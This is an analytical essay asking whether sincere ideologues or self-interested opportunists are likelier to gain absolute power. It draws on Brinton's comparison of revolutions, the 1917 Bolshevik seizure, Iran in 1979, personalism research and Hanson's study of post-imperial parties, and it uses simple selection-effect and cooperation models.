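# Whether committed ideologues or pragmatic opportunists are likelier to win absolute power

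## What separates an ideologue from an opportunist, and what would it mean for one of them to be likelier to win?

Absolute power is rule that no other person or institution can check or remove. The few people who have come close to it did not all want it for the same reason. Pol Pot, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, forced the population of the cities into labour camps because he believed peasants were the country's only deserving workers. Mobutu Sese Seko, the corrupt ruler of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, appears to have wanted mostly money and the office that supplied it. In *Only In It for Power and Wealth?*, a doctoral study of dictators' motives, Thorsen (2020) points out that formal theories of dictatorship nearly always assume a ruler like Mobutu, partly because he is easier to model, while scholars who study a single regime in depth often find other motives.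 Which kind of person is typical among dictators is a separate question from which kind is likelier to become one, and the answers to both depend on how "ideologue" and "opportunist" are defined.

### What each of them finally wants

An ideologue is a power-seeker whose main aim is to make society fit a creed he sincerely holds, whatever means he uses. An opportunist is a power-seeker whose main aim is his own power, wealth or status, and who adopts and drops creeds as they serve him. Thorsen draws nearly the same distinction. She defines self-interest narrowly because, if it meant getting whatever one wants, everyone would be self-interested by definition and there would be nothing left to investigate. She defines ideology as a sincere view of what a good and just world looks like that extends beyond the ruler's own family and friends. A creed that favours one tribe or class and excludes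 everyone else still counts, so the definition doesn't imply that ideologues are nicer than opportunists.

The economist Congleton (2020), in *Governance by True Believers*, divides people into three types. Pure pragmatists care about their own health, comfort, wealth and power, and perhaps their family's. Ordinary idealists also have principles, but trade them off against comfort and safety. True believers have at least one duty that outranks everything else, including their own lives. Congleton models their choices as lexicographic, meaning that a true believer spends time and money on ordinary goods only after he has met his supreme duties. True believers still eat and work, partly because most duties require a living person to perform them and partly because many supreme duties have a limit. Someone who must pray several times a day, for example, can finish praying and go to work. A true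 believer may therefore look quite ordinary until a crisis comes.

Under this definition, a person is an ideologue if his creed is his main aim, even if he would not die for it.

### Flexibility is a separate matter

The word "pragmatist" causes confusion because Congleton uses it to mean a selfish person, while Thorsen uses it in the everyday sense of someone who is flexible about means, whatever their goals.

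Her example of someone both strongly ideological and pragmatic is Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. He believed in national development under an educated elite, and as a student in London he was already telling his fellow students that people like them had to go home and lead. But he was flexible enough about means that he might be mistaken for an opportunist. "I am interested in what works," he said in 2009. His People's Action Party allied with the left because its leaders saw that they could not win alone. The communist faction broke away in 1961, and Lee's government jailed many left-wing activists without trial.

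Thorsen classes Lee as an ideologue because of how he treated people he needed. A ruler's winning coalition is the supporters he must keep to stay in power, and Lee's came to consist mainly of his own government and the party's top leaders. An opportunist would have pampered them. Lee brought corruption charges against senior party figures, including the minister of national development in 1986. From the 1970s he also pressed his own generation of colleagues to retire, and by 1988 he was the only one left. Many of them resented it. He provided free education to people whose support he did not depend on, and he gave tax deductions to educated women who had children, a eugenic scheme that was bound to cost him popularity. He then stepped down while the public still liked him.

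Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lee chose his successor and stayed on as an adviser, so he gave up less by leaving office than he might have. Pushing out old colleagues can also suit a ruler who fears them, and Thorsen concedes that Singapore's growth would have helped a selfish ruler too. The eugenics is harder to explain as opportunism, since it is difficult to see what a man who only wanted to keep his job would have gained from it.

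Pol Pot was an inflexible ideologue. His regime hunted down ethnic Vietnamese even though Vietnam's army was capable of removing him, which it did in 1979. The contrast with Lee shows that ideologues differ in flexibility, so an argument that flexibility helps people win doesn't by itself favor opportunists. If winning requires a readiness to switch allies and drop slogans, some ideologues have it, but an opportunist is also free to give up the goal itself.

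Ideologues and opportunists are hard to tell apart while they are rising, because both need power, and they remain hard to tell apart while a ruler is in danger. A dictator who loses office may face prison, exile or death, so, as Thorsen argues, even a sincere believer under threat will put his safety before his programme. After surviving a coup attempt in 2002, Hugo Chávez of Venezuela centralised power and spent more on his own security, while continuing his socialist programme. A ruler's motives are easier to see in calm periods, when he can do as he likes. But even then, a man who wants power for its own sake is hard to distinguish from an ideologue who thinks his programme needs ever more control, because both keep gathering power in calm and danger alike.

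### Radicals, true believers and fanatics

"Radical" and "moderate" describe how far someone wants to depart from the existing order, not how sincerely they hold their views. An opportunist can adopt a radical programme when crowds reward one, and a moderate can hold moderate views with complete conviction. Evidence that radicals beat moderates therefore does not by itself show that ideologues beat opportunists.

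A radical is not necessarily a fanatic. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and co-authors (2026) give the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence, sought coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. On their definition, a fanatic combines absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each of these comes in degrees, and they think the danger is greatest when all three are strong. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds his beliefs as probabilities and could still change his mind. Similarly, a person without the hatred would lack the motive for mass harm, and one who hated but was unwilling to use violence would not act on the hatred.

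The philosopher Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, gets to a similar place by asking what was wrong with an older definition. Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant thought of the fanatic as someone with an unwavering commitment to an ideal, who will not expose it to criticism and who believes it has some backing beyond reason, such as a revelation. Katsafanas calls this person a true believer and objects that many true believers are harmless. Pope Francis seems to meet all the conditions. So does a Buddhist sage devoted to extinguishing the self. Both are peaceful. (Anyone who doubts that Francis puts his core beliefs beyond criticism can, he suggests, imagine a slightly different Francis who does.)

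Katsafanas argues that fanaticism requires several features that reinforce one another. The fanatic treats a value as sacred, beyond question or trade-off, and needs it to be sacred to hold his own personality together. He feels that the value loses standing when other people reject it, and he identifies with a group that shares his devotion. The feeling that dissent damages the value explains much of his hostility to people who disagree. Katsafanas's example is an opponent of same-sex marriage who does not expect fewer traditional weddings, but who thinks traditional marriage becomes less sacred once other couples can use the name. Such a person takes mere disagreement as an attack. The Amish, by contrast, keep their sacred values without minding whether the rest of the country shares them. Katsafanas claims only that these features dispose people to violence, not that they guarantee it.

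Congleton draws much the same distinction from an economic perspective. The economist Peter Bernholz had traced totalitarian regimes to belief systems whose adherents are willing to die for their values and want everyone in society to share them. Congleton defines true believers only by their willingness to die for their values, and argues that some of them favour limited, liberal government.

Althaus and co-authors include readiness for violence in their definition of fanaticism, whereas Katsafanas tries to explain it from the fanatic's psychology. The first account is easier to use for classifying dead rulers, because historians can document threats and killings but can hardly examine a fragile self. Under neither account can we infer a leader's motive from his movement. Althaus and co-authors note that fanatical movements contain conformists and cynical opportunists as well as believers,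 and a person can impose an ideal by force while privately doubting it.

### From office to absolute power

Taking office seldom brings absolute power with it. Political scientists describe the remaining distance in terms of personalism, the degree to which a dictator, and not a party or army, controls appointments, forces and policy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, use data on 200 dictatorships since the Second World War to explain, among other things, how some dictators concentrated great power at the expense of the elite around them. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, take apart the index that came out of this research, which runs from 0 to 1 and rests on eight signs:

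- In party and government: office depends on personal loyalty to the leader; he founds a new support party after seizing power; he controls appointments to the party's executive committee; that committee is absent or merely approves his decisions.
- In the security forces: he personally controls the security apparatus; he promotes loyal officers or retires others; he creates a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself; he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

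The group that put a ruler in power stands between him and absolute power. Svolik (2009) models a conflict in which the dictator uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Their threat is believable in a contested dictatorship but no longer in an established one. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda collect conditions that weaken the threat, among them quarrels among the allies, oil revenue, a foreign protector and a coup that has just failed. Many rulers lose power before they can gain much more of it. Half of the leaders in their data are gone within about five years, while among those who last, personalism keeps rising quickly for roughly twenty. Absolute power in the strict sense is the extreme of personalism, and perhaps nobody has quite reached it, since a ruler's own guards can always kill him.

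None of the eight signs has anything to do with what the ruler believes. An ideologue and an opportunist could have identical scores.

### Three questions in one

Whether ideologues or opportunists are likelier to win absolute power depends on who tries for supreme office, who succeeds among those who try, and who turns the office into absolute power. Ideologues could have the advantage at one of these stages and opportunists at another.

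A selection effect is a pattern among winners that comes from who entered or survived the contest, not from what winning did to them. Thorsen argues that one such effect favours ideologues. The climb to the top of an autocracy is demanding and sometimes fatal, and a person who only wants to be rich would do better in business, so the hardest routes, such as years as a guerrilla, should put off self-seekers. She observes that few rulers appear on lists of the world's richest people, though she grants that dictators hide their fortunes. Her argument is more convincing about people who want wealth than about people who want power, since a business career doesn't offer command of an army. She also acknowledges that years of fighting can turn people into believers, which complicates the argument. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, whose theory of political survival she disputes, suppose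 instead that most dictators wanted power so they could exploit it.

The numbers who try and their chances of success combine in a simple formula:

*ideologues' share of winners = (N<sub>I</sub> × p<sub>I</sub>) ÷ (N<sub>I</sub> × p<sub>I</sub> + N<sub>O</sub> × p<sub>O</sub>)*

Even if each ideologue is likelier to win than each opportunist, most winners can still be opportunists if far more opportunists try. Suppose 1,000 people try for supreme office, of whom 50 are ideologues and 950 are opportunists. If 4% of the ideologues and 0.4% of the opportunists succeed, an average of 2 ideologues and 3.8 opportunists will win. Each ideologue is ten times likelier to succeed, but ideologues are only 34% of the winners (2 ÷ 5.8). For the winners to split evenly, each ideologue would have to be 19 times likelier to succeed (950 ÷ 50).

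Reasoning backwards from the winners leads to the same mistake. A historian who finds that 34% of rulers were ideologues cannot conclude whether conviction helped or hurt them, because the figure would be the same if 340 of the 1,000 contenders had been ideologues and everyone had had an equal chance.

The last step is to multiply each product by the fraction of office-holders who go on to win absolute power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the ideologues who take office do so, and a quarter of the opportunists. That leaves 1 ideologue and 0.95 opportunists, so ideologues, though a clear minority of those who took office, are a slim majority of the absolute rulers.

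Biographies and collections of dictators, such as Thorsen's samples, cover only people who won. They can show what share of winners were ideologues, but not how often ideologues succeed, though comparing hard and easy roads to power offers a hint about who tries. Estimating a success rate requires data on the losers too. Civil war datasets include rebel groups that lost, so they are the most useful evidence on who succeeds among those who try, but they classify groups by their creeds and reveal little about whether the leaders believed in them. Histories of revolutions also help because they follow rival factions through one struggle, but the cases are few and historians usually sort the factions into radicals and moderates rather than ideologues and opportunists. Party politics offers evidence on who reaches office, since losing candidates leave records. Theories of how groups hold together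 can explain why one type might succeed more often, but not how much more often. Personalism scores track the passage from office to absolute power, but they can show which type completes it only once someone adds the rulers' motives.

There is very little direct evidence about who tries to win absolute power. Collecting it would require a census of would-be rulers, including those who gave up early, and a reliable record of what each one wanted.

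## Why did radicals defeat moderates in the great revolutions?

In *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), the historian Crane Brinton compared the English revolution of the 1640s, the American revolution, the French revolution of 1789 and the Russian revolution of 1917. He found that in all but the American, moderates took over from the old regime and radicals then drove them out.

The factions had little in common from one country to the next. England's moderates were Presbyterians, who wanted a single national church and a king answerable to Parliament. Its radicals were Independents, Puritans who wanted each congregation to govern itself. Their strength lay in Parliament's New Model Army, which Oliver Cromwell came to dominate. In France, power passed from constitutional monarchists to the Girondins, republicans who decided early in 1793 that the revolution had gone far enough, and then to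 the Montagnards, who controlled the network of Jacobin clubs. Russia's moderates were liberals, Mensheviks and most of the Socialist Revolutionaries, and its radicals were Lenin's Bolsheviks. Brinton sorts these factions by how much change they wanted, so his book bears only indirectly on whether ideologues beat opportunists.

### How the moderates lost

Brinton argues that moderates naturally take power when the old regime falls, and so inherit its debts, its worn-out institutions and, before long, some of its unpopularity. Their more radical allies stay outside the government and bear no responsibility for governing. The radicals also gain control of the organisations that both groups had built to fight the old regime, and these grow into a second government.

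Brinton calls this dual sovereignty, and writers on Russia usually call it dual power. It differs from ordinary opposition because people obey the rival body. In 1917 the soviets, elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants, ran courts and factory militias in the Urals, and the Saratov soviet arrested manufacturers and confiscated a Belgian-owned tramway. In France, Jacobin clubs acted before the legislature did against Catholic priests who rejected the revolution's church settlement. In *The History of the Russian Revolution*, Leon Trotsky, who helped lead the Bolshevik seizure of power, describes the same thing in England, where the army set up its own council of soldiers' and officers' deputies beside the Presbyterian Parliament. In June 1647 a junior officer named Joyce took custody of the captured king, Charles I, and is said to have pointed to his troops when Charles asked what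 commission he had.

Moderates facing a rival government can suppress it, try to take it over, or leave it alone. According to Brinton, they did some of each, and the mixture helped their enemies. Suppression was awkward because they had come to power in the name of free speech and free assembly, and most of them believed in both. When Alexander Kerensky's government tried to curb the Bolsheviks after street violence in July 1917, people protested that this was a return to tsarism. Ministers didn't have time to take over the rival bodies, and few had the taste for rough politics that it required. The French constitutional monarchists left the Jacobins and founded their own club, which never spread beyond wealthy and intellectual circles in Paris. In the provinces, Jacobins would hire thugs to break up a moderate club's meeting and then ask the town authorities to close the club as a public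 nuisance.

Moderates also had trouble seeing former comrades as enemies. They distrusted the conservatives they had just overthrown and hoped to outbid the radicals for popular support, so they kept moving left. Brinton argues that in each country one measure lost them support on the right without gaining them any on the left. In France it was the Civil Constitution of the Clergy of 1790, which let local voters, including Protestants, Jews and atheists, elect Catholic priests and bishops. No pope could accept that, and devout Catholics turned against the revolution. The radicals didn't want the new church either, so the moderates were left defending an institution that hardly anyone wanted. In England a bill to abolish bishops pushed moderate Anglicans towards the king, and the Independents could soon say that presbyters were no better than bishops. In Russia the Petrograd soviet issued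 Order Number One, which put elected soldiers' committees in charge of weapons. It convinced conservative officers that the revolution had nothing to offer them, but it did not persuade the soldiers to go on fighting.

War made the moderates' problems worse. The Presbyterians could not finish the civil war without Cromwell and the Independents. The Girondins had pushed for war in 1792, and they fell in June 1793 after a spring of defeats. Russia's moderates inherited a losing war and continued it. Brinton thinks people committed to debate and individual liberty make poor war leaders because war rewards central command and unquestioning loyalty, though he admits the reasons are less clear than the pattern.

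### What the radicals had

In Brinton's account, the radicals were few, devoted, disciplined and loyal to their leaders. The New Model Army had 22,000 to 40,000 men in a country of three to five million people. The Jacobins had at most about 500,000 members among more than twenty million French people, and the Bolsheviks were under 1% of Russia's population. The New Model Army trained harder than any earlier English force, and Jacobin clubs regularly examined and expelled their own members. Both moderates and radicals had accused Mirabeau and Kerensky of aiming at dictatorship, but Robespierre's and Lenin's followers cheered when their leaders gathered far more power.

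At decisive moments, the radicals used force quickly and sparingly. In December 1648 Colonel Pride stood with soldiers at the door of the House of Commons and turned away 96 Presbyterians. On 2 June 1793 militiamen surrounded the French Convention. The deputies looked for a way out through the gardens, found men with bayonets at every gate, and went back inside to vote for the arrest of 22 Girondins.

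Brinton thinks the moderates lost because they were realists, not because they were idealists in a harsh world. They used the grand language of the revolution as politicians normally do, without expecting to act on it to the letter, while the radical leaders meant it. The radical leaders were also capable administrators with few scruples about means, which makes them flexible ideologues. Lenin, for instance, told his colleagues before the October rising that it was senseless to wait for an elected assembly that would clearly not support them.

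This part of the book comes closest to the contest between ideologues and opportunists, but its evidence is thin. Brinton infers sincerity from conduct, and a good enough actor would have behaved the same way. He half concedes this when he writes that leadership in the crisis went to men with some fanatical idealism or at least the ability to act the part, although he later says that nearly all hypocrites are incapable of such a performance. He also names an exception, Joseph Fouché, who seems to have taken part in the French Terror to save himself, and who survived both the Terror and the reaction against it. Opportunists could evidently prosper among the radicals, even if Brinton is right that they seldom led.

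### The Bolsheviks in 1917

The Russian case is the best documented, and it supports some parts of Brinton's argument much better than others. (The dates below follow the calendar Russia then used, which ran 13 days behind the Western one.)

The tsar fell in February 1917. A Provisional Government of liberals took office and promised elections to a Constituent Assembly, which would design a permanent political system. The Petrograd soviet, led by moderate socialists, stood beside it. Trotsky points out that these socialists, oddly, had power within reach and tried to hand it to the liberals, whereas in England and France each side of the dual power had tried to destroy the other.

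The Bolsheviks were then a minor party, with no more than 40,000 to 45,000 members after February, according to the official Soviet *History of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (Bolsheviks)*. In April, Lenin wrote in *A Dual Power* (1917) that the Provisional Government deserved to fall but that nobody could overthrow it while the soviets supported it. He rejected any seizure of power by a minority and said his side first had to win over the majority.

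Over the following months the government stayed in the war and put off the elections, and support for the Bolsheviks grew. After a premature rising in July, Lenin went into hiding. At the end of August the army's commander, General Kornilov, attempted a coup from the right, and the Bolsheviks helped to organise the forces that stopped him. They then won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. According to Macmillan's *Trotsky and the Seizure of Power*, a textbook account, party membership rose from 50,000 to 240,000. In October Trotsky used a false story of German and counter-revolutionary plots to persuade the Petrograd soviet to create a military-revolutionary committee under his leadership. The committee won over the garrison. Printers asked it for instructions before they set suspicious leaflets, so it could block its opponents' propaganda. On the night of 24 October its forces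 began seizing key buildings, and they took the capital with almost no bloodshed. Moscow fell after a week of fighting.

Historians disagree about what kind of party the Bolsheviks were. In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), the historian Alexander Rabinowitch describes two older accounts. Soviet writers saw a popular rising under a highly disciplined party that Lenin directed brilliantly. Western writers mostly saw a military coup by a small, united and conspiratorial organisation with little popular support. The two accounts disagreed about popular support, but both credited the party with tight discipline, as Brinton did.

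In his *Preface* (2026), Rabinowitch recalls blaming the July fiasco on the party's loose structure and assuming that it must have tightened up before October. He found from the records that it had not. The Central Committee was split in July, and most of its members had not wanted the rising. In mid-September Lenin sent two letters from Finland demanding that his colleagues start organising an armed overthrow "at once", but for the time being they ignored him. Rabinowitch thinks they understood the extent of support in the capital better than Lenin did. He credits the victory to a party that tolerated disagreement and followed shifts in popular mood, and to a popular programme: immediate peace, land and bread, and government by soviets in which several socialist parties would share power until the Constituent Assembly met.

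Steve Smith, another historian of the period, accepts in *Year One in Petrograd* that workers and soldiers in the capital supported the takeover, but he finds the claim about the party's flexibility more contentious. The ignored letters are still hard to reconcile with Brinton's picture of followers devoted to their leader. But the party did organise an insurrection soon afterwards, and Trotsky's committee carried it out with great precision. A loose party may have been better at attracting supporters, while a much smaller group within it may have supplied the discipline for the insurrection.

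Small size explains less than Brinton supposed. The Socialist Revolutionaries had about a million members, according to History Hit's *How Did the Bolsheviks Come to Power?*, and they too were under 1% of the population. Brinton also plays down the Bolsheviks' gains at the polls. In Moscow's district elections, the Socialist Revolutionaries won 58% of 647,000 votes in June, and the Bolsheviks won 52% of only 381,000 in September. He concludes that ordinary voters had dropped out and let the radicals win. Many clearly had, but apathy can't fully explain the Bolsheviks' gains, because they took half of Moscow's vote again in November, when the whole country was voting and the Socialist Revolutionaries fell to 8% in the city.

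That November vote was for the Constituent Assembly. Lewis Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly* explains that it began on 12 November, after the Provisional Government had fallen, and not just before the coup, where Brinton places it. Lenin let the vote go ahead, and his party lost. The Socialist Revolutionaries, counting all their factions, won about half of the 42 million votes, and the Bolsheviks won about ten million, or 24%. Lenin then argued that a republic of soviets was a higher form of democracy than an elected assembly. The assembly met once, on 5 January 1918, and Red Guards kept the delegates from returning the next day.

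How could a party with a quarter of the votes win? In an essay two years later, Lenin (1919) answered that a revolution, like a battle, depends on having overwhelming strength at the decisive place and moment. He used figures from 54 of the 79 constituencies:

| | Bolsheviks | Socialist Revolutionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Petrograd and Moscow cities | 837,000 | 218,000 |
| Northern and Western fronts | 1,133,000 | 421,000 |
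| Romanian front | 167,000 | 679,000 |
| Volga and Black Earth provinces | 1,116,000 | 4,734,000 |
| Siberia | 274,000 | 2,095,000 |

The Bolsheviks were strongest in the two main cities and among the troops nearest those cities, while most of their rivals' voters were peasants far away. Lenin had an interest in proving to European socialists that a majority was unnecessary, and he exaggerates somewhat when he calls the armed forces half Bolshevik, since his own figures give about 40%. But the Bolsheviks did not invent the election returns, which came from N. V. Svyatitsky's article in a collection that the Socialist Revolutionaries published.

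Many supporters of soviet power had expected several socialist parties to share it, so those votes don't show that people wanted one-party rule. Conviction may have helped the Bolsheviks hold together and act, but they also needed a popular promise, which they later broke, and opponents who had failed to end the war or hold an election in time.

### Revolutions in which the radicals lost

Brinton picked revolutions that had succeeded and that everyone already regarded as important. He knew this was a limitation and warned readers not to extend his conclusions to other cases. Because of this selection effect, a list of great revolutions is likely to contain too many radical victories. A revolution in which moderates keep control may look like a reform, and one that conservatives crush may look like a riot.

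America is an exception on Brinton's own list. Its revolutionaries were probably no more than 10% of the population, and in 1774 radicals captured a network of committees and congresses that rivalled the legal government. Yet the country never reached radical dictatorship, despite eight years of war. Brinton suggests that the revolution was largely a territorial revolt against a distant ruler, but he declines to explain why the moderates survived. The case shows at least that moderates can survive dual power and war.

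In the revolutions of 1848, which Brinton set aside as mostly failures, both moderates and conservatives defeated radicals. Parisians overthrew their king in February, and in April French men elected a largely moderate and conservative assembly. When the government moved to close the workshops it had opened for the unemployed, Parisian workers rose in June, and General Cavaignac's troops crushed them within days. In Prussia the king kept his army. Marx and Engels, in a passage Trotsky quotes, wrote that the Prussian liberals in office never doubted that the old government's forces would serve them. Royal troops marched into Berlin in November, about ten days after imperial troops retook Vienna.

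Germany in 1918 and 1919 is a closer comparison with Russia, because it also had workers' and soldiers' councils alongside a moderate socialist government. Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht wanted the councils to rule, and the Social Democrats defeated them. Trotsky attributes this to a different balance of class forces, but he also says that nobody can calculate the balance before the fight, so his explanation amounts to saying that the stronger side won. A more useful difference is that the Social Democrats had an agreement with the army command and could call on volunteer units to put down the rising of January 1919. French moderates also had loyal troops in June 1848, but Kerensky had too few in October 1917. Brinton observes that governments seldom fall until they lose the use of their soldiers and police. He applies this to old regimes, but it seems equally true of the moderates who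 replace them.

In most of the revolutions of 1989, moderates never faced such a contest with radicals. In Poland and Hungary the communist governments negotiated the terms of elections with the opposition. In Czechoslovakia mass protests brought the dissident playwright Václav Havel to the presidency within weeks, and free elections followed in June 1990. No armed radical movement had built a rival government, none of these countries was at war, and the Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks. The new leaders also held elections quickly, which Russia's Provisional Government had not done. Romania's revolution was bloodier, and soldiers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, but no radical faction displaced the moderates there either. Ion Iliescu, a former senior communist, took over.

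Iran's 1979 revolution closely followed the sequence in Brinton's book, published four decades earlier. In February, Ayatollah Khomeini appointed Mehdi Bazargan, a religious liberal, as prime minister of a provisional government. Local committees, revolutionary courts and later the Revolutionary Guards took orders from Khomeini's circle, not Bazargan, who complained that he had the title without the power. He resigned in November, two days after militant students seized the American embassy. Abolhassan Banisadr, who became president in 1980, tried to use the war with Iraq to build support in the army, but the clerical party controlled parliament, the courts and the Guards, and it removed him in June 1981.

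Iran also departs from the pattern. Khomeini had appointed the moderates himself, so he was not leading a faction that fought its way up from outside. He also held a referendum on an Islamic republic within two months of the monarchy's fall and won it overwhelmingly, whereas Brinton thought that rising radicals dared not risk a popular vote. Iran therefore supports Brinton's account of dual power much better than his belief that radicals must be a small minority.

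Like Brinton's, these cases are not a random sample, so counting them would not give a radical's odds of winning. But they suggest that the odds improve when the old army has broken up, people already obey a rival organisation's orders, and the moderates are stuck in a war or crisis they can't end.

### Who ruled afterwards

Driving out the moderates left open who would rule alone. Brinton found that the English, French and Russian revolutions all ended in something like a one-man dictatorship, under Cromwell, Bonaparte and Stalin. He argues that this happened because the radicals concentrated power to fight their enemies, while the upheaval weakened the laws and habits that used to make people obey. When the fervour fades, somebody takes over the concentrated power, often a man with an army.

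Cromwell already led the radicals when they won. He dissolved what remained of Parliament in April 1653, less than five years after Pride's Purge, and became Lord Protector that December. He had also suppressed groups more radical than his own, such as the Levellers, who wanted something close to modern democracy. The monarchy returned in 1660, two years after his death.

In France the radicals' leaders did not live to see Napoleon's dictatorship. Robespierre sent rival revolutionaries to the guillotine in the spring of 1794 and was guillotined himself in July. The deputies who brought him down were outwardly orthodox Jacobins, but many were involved in war profiteering and bribery and feared a man known as the Incorruptible. People with a strong interest in saving their money and their lives thus beat the most sincere radical among them, but they did not win absolute power either. Five years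 later Napoleon Bonaparte, a general who had made his name in the revolution's wars, seized power from the government that succeeded them.

Most of the radicals who beat the moderates in October 1917 later lost to one of their own colleagues, Stalin. He had been a Bolshevik since the party's early days but was less prominent than Lenin or Trotsky at the time, and he needed about a decade to defeat his rivals. By 1938, Brinton noted, the regime had killed almost all the Bolsheviks who had ruled during the revolutionary crisis. Whether Stalin still believed in the party's creed is disputed.

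A revolution can end in one-man rule even when the moderates win. French moderates won in June 1848, and that December voters chose Bonaparte's nephew, Louis-Napoleon, as president. He seized full power in 1851 and made himself emperor a year later.

Khomeini is the clearest case of a radical leader who won a revolution and kept power. He set out his doctrine of clerical rule in lectures in 1970, the 1979 constitution gave him supreme authority based on that doctrine, and he held it until he died in 1989. Like Cromwell, he was already the dominant figure in his camp when the moderates fell. Robespierre was never as secure, because he governed through committees and a Convention whose members could vote for his arrest.

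## How can shared conviction help a group win?

Anyone who wants to seize a state needs other people to take risks for him before they know whether he will win. Bolshevik activists risked prison, and rebels risk death. If the movement succeeds, its sympathisers benefit whether they fought or stayed at home, so each has a reason to leave the danger to others. If enough of them do, the movement fails even though they all wanted it to succeed. Social scientists call this the free-rider problem.

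Established organisations get members to cooperate by rewarding and punishing individuals. An army promotes good soldiers and jails deserters, and a governing party hands out jobs. A new movement has little to hand out. Its promises are even less credible when the old order has just collapsed, because a ministry in which it offers someone a post may not exist next year. The political scientist Stephen Hanson argues in *Post-Imperial Democracies* (2010) that a creed is most useful in these conditions.

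### A longer time horizon

Hanson defines an ideology as a clear and consistent statement of who belongs in a desired political order. Leninists want a state based on the working class and led by professional revolutionaries, Nazis wanted one for "Aryans", and committed liberals want one built around individual citizens and property owners. Most people's political loyalties are much vaguer. Hanson says that ordinary people often find genuine ideologues obnoxious, and that committing to one definition of politics closes off options that might later be useful.

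Keeping options open is sensible in settled times, but Hanson argues that in chaos, people who do so change plans too often to follow any strategy for long. Converts to a clear creed can picture the order they are working for and their own place in it, so they are willing to wait for their reward. In an earlier paper on Russian parties, Hanson puts this in economists' terms by saying that converts discount the future gains from working together less heavily than other people do.

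We can make Hanson's verbal argument exact with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation. The numbers here are illustrative and not his. Suppose two members of a movement decide each month whether to work for it or shirk. If both work, each gets a reward, R = 3. If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the worker gets 0. If both shirk, each gets P = 1. In a single month, a member always gets more by shirking, 5 instead of 3 if the other works and 1 instead of 0 if the other shirks.

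Over many months, a member who shirks may lose his partner's help. Suppose each works as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other shirks. Let *w* be the weight a member puts on next month compared with this one. Working every month is worth R + *w*R + *w*²R and so on, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − *w*). Shirking brings T now and P in every later month, which adds up to T + *w*P ÷ (1 − *w*). Working is at least as good when

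*w ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)*

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.5.

The weight depends on the member's patience and on how likely he thinks the movement is to survive the month. If its collapse would leave him with nothing, the weight is the product of the two. A member with patience 0.9 who gives the movement a 40% chance has a weight of 0.36. Staying loyal is worth about 4.7 to him and shirking about 5.6, so he shirks. A believer who is equally patient but puts the chance at 90% has a weight of 0.81. Loyalty is worth about 15.8 to him and shirking about 9.3, so he stays loyal.

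Believers don't have to be right at the start about their movement's chances. With patience of 0.9, anyone who puts the movement's chance of survival above about 56% will stay, and the movement is more likely to survive if its members stay. Hanson therefore compares successful party ideologies to self-fulfilling prophecies.

In the model, passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each member expects the other to shirk, both will, however patient they are. A creed may help here too, by showing converts whom they can count on. The model also assumes that someone notices a shirker, which is realistic in a cell of ten people but not in a party of 100,000, where one idle member makes no visible difference. Shared optimism should therefore help a movement's core activists most, because they know one another and can see who has stopped turning up.

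### Parties after the fall of an empire

Hanson tested his argument on three countries where an empire had collapsed and its core nation then held reasonably fair elections for at least a decade: France from 1870 to 1886, Germany from 1918 to 1934, and Russia from 1992 to 2008. Each had a constitution that many people regarded as illegitimate, a struggle between president and parliament, and severe economic trouble. But France became a stable republic, Germany became a Nazi dictatorship, and in Russia all the independent parties faded and President Vladimir Putin ruled without needing them.

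He asked whether each party's founders had been clear and consistent about who belonged in the political order they wanted, and whether the party had managed to build and keep a national network of activists. In the book's *Conclusion* he reports that 15 of 16 parties fit his hypothesis. They sort roughly as follows:

| | Clear creed, lasting organisation | No clear creed, organisation failed |
|---|---|---|
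| France | Republicans, legitimists | Orléanists, Bonapartists |
| Germany | Social Democrats, German National People's Party, Communists, Nazis | German People's Party, German Democratic Party, Independent Social Democrats |
| Russia | Communist Party, Liberal Democratic Party | Liberal parties, "parties of power" serving factions of the ruling elite |

Germany's Catholic Centre Party is the exception. It held together until Hitler took power in 1933, even though its leaders never settled on a clear idea of who belonged in the German political order.

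France is the most persuasive of the three cases because Hanson added it on theoretical grounds, before he knew how its parties had fared. He had developed the hypothesis by comparing Germany with Russia. In France, the Orléanists, who wanted a constitutional monarchy, and the Bonapartists, who wanted Napoleon's family back, began with more money and more experienced people. But the two parties with clear creeds outdid them. The Legitimists wanted a king by divine right and a dominant Catholic Church. The Republicans, led by Léon Gambetta, wanted a secular state that included everyone. Much of the middle class liked neither but chose the Republicans, and the republic they founded lasted about 70 years.

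The French winners were thus committed believers in a system that prevents anyone from holding absolute power. The same may be true of some later democrats. *Sovietology, Post-Sovietology* (Hanson, 2003) cites Michael McFaul's finding that democracy was more likely to succeed after communism where ideologically committed democrats had gained decisive power than where opposing camps shared it. If conviction helps people organise, it helps democrats as well as would-be dictators.

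A party can also build a lasting organisation and still not win power. Of the eight parties in the table's first column, only the French republicans and the Nazis came to dominate the regime that followed. Hanson says a clear ideology is necessary but not sufficient. In his account, which party wins depends on whom the army, senior officials and the wealthy back, and they can only back a party that still exists. In Russia they backed the president. Putin, whom Hanson describes as having no ideology of his own, won and faced no party strong enough to stop him.

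Hanson puts the Independent Social Democrats among the parties without a clear creed, although they stood to the left of the Social Democrats. This is consistent, because he is measuring clarity, not radicalism. But hindsight may have influenced his coding, since a party that split is easy to describe afterwards as unclear, and one that lasted can look more coherent than it was. The 16 parties were also not independent tests, because several of them competed for the same voters and activists.

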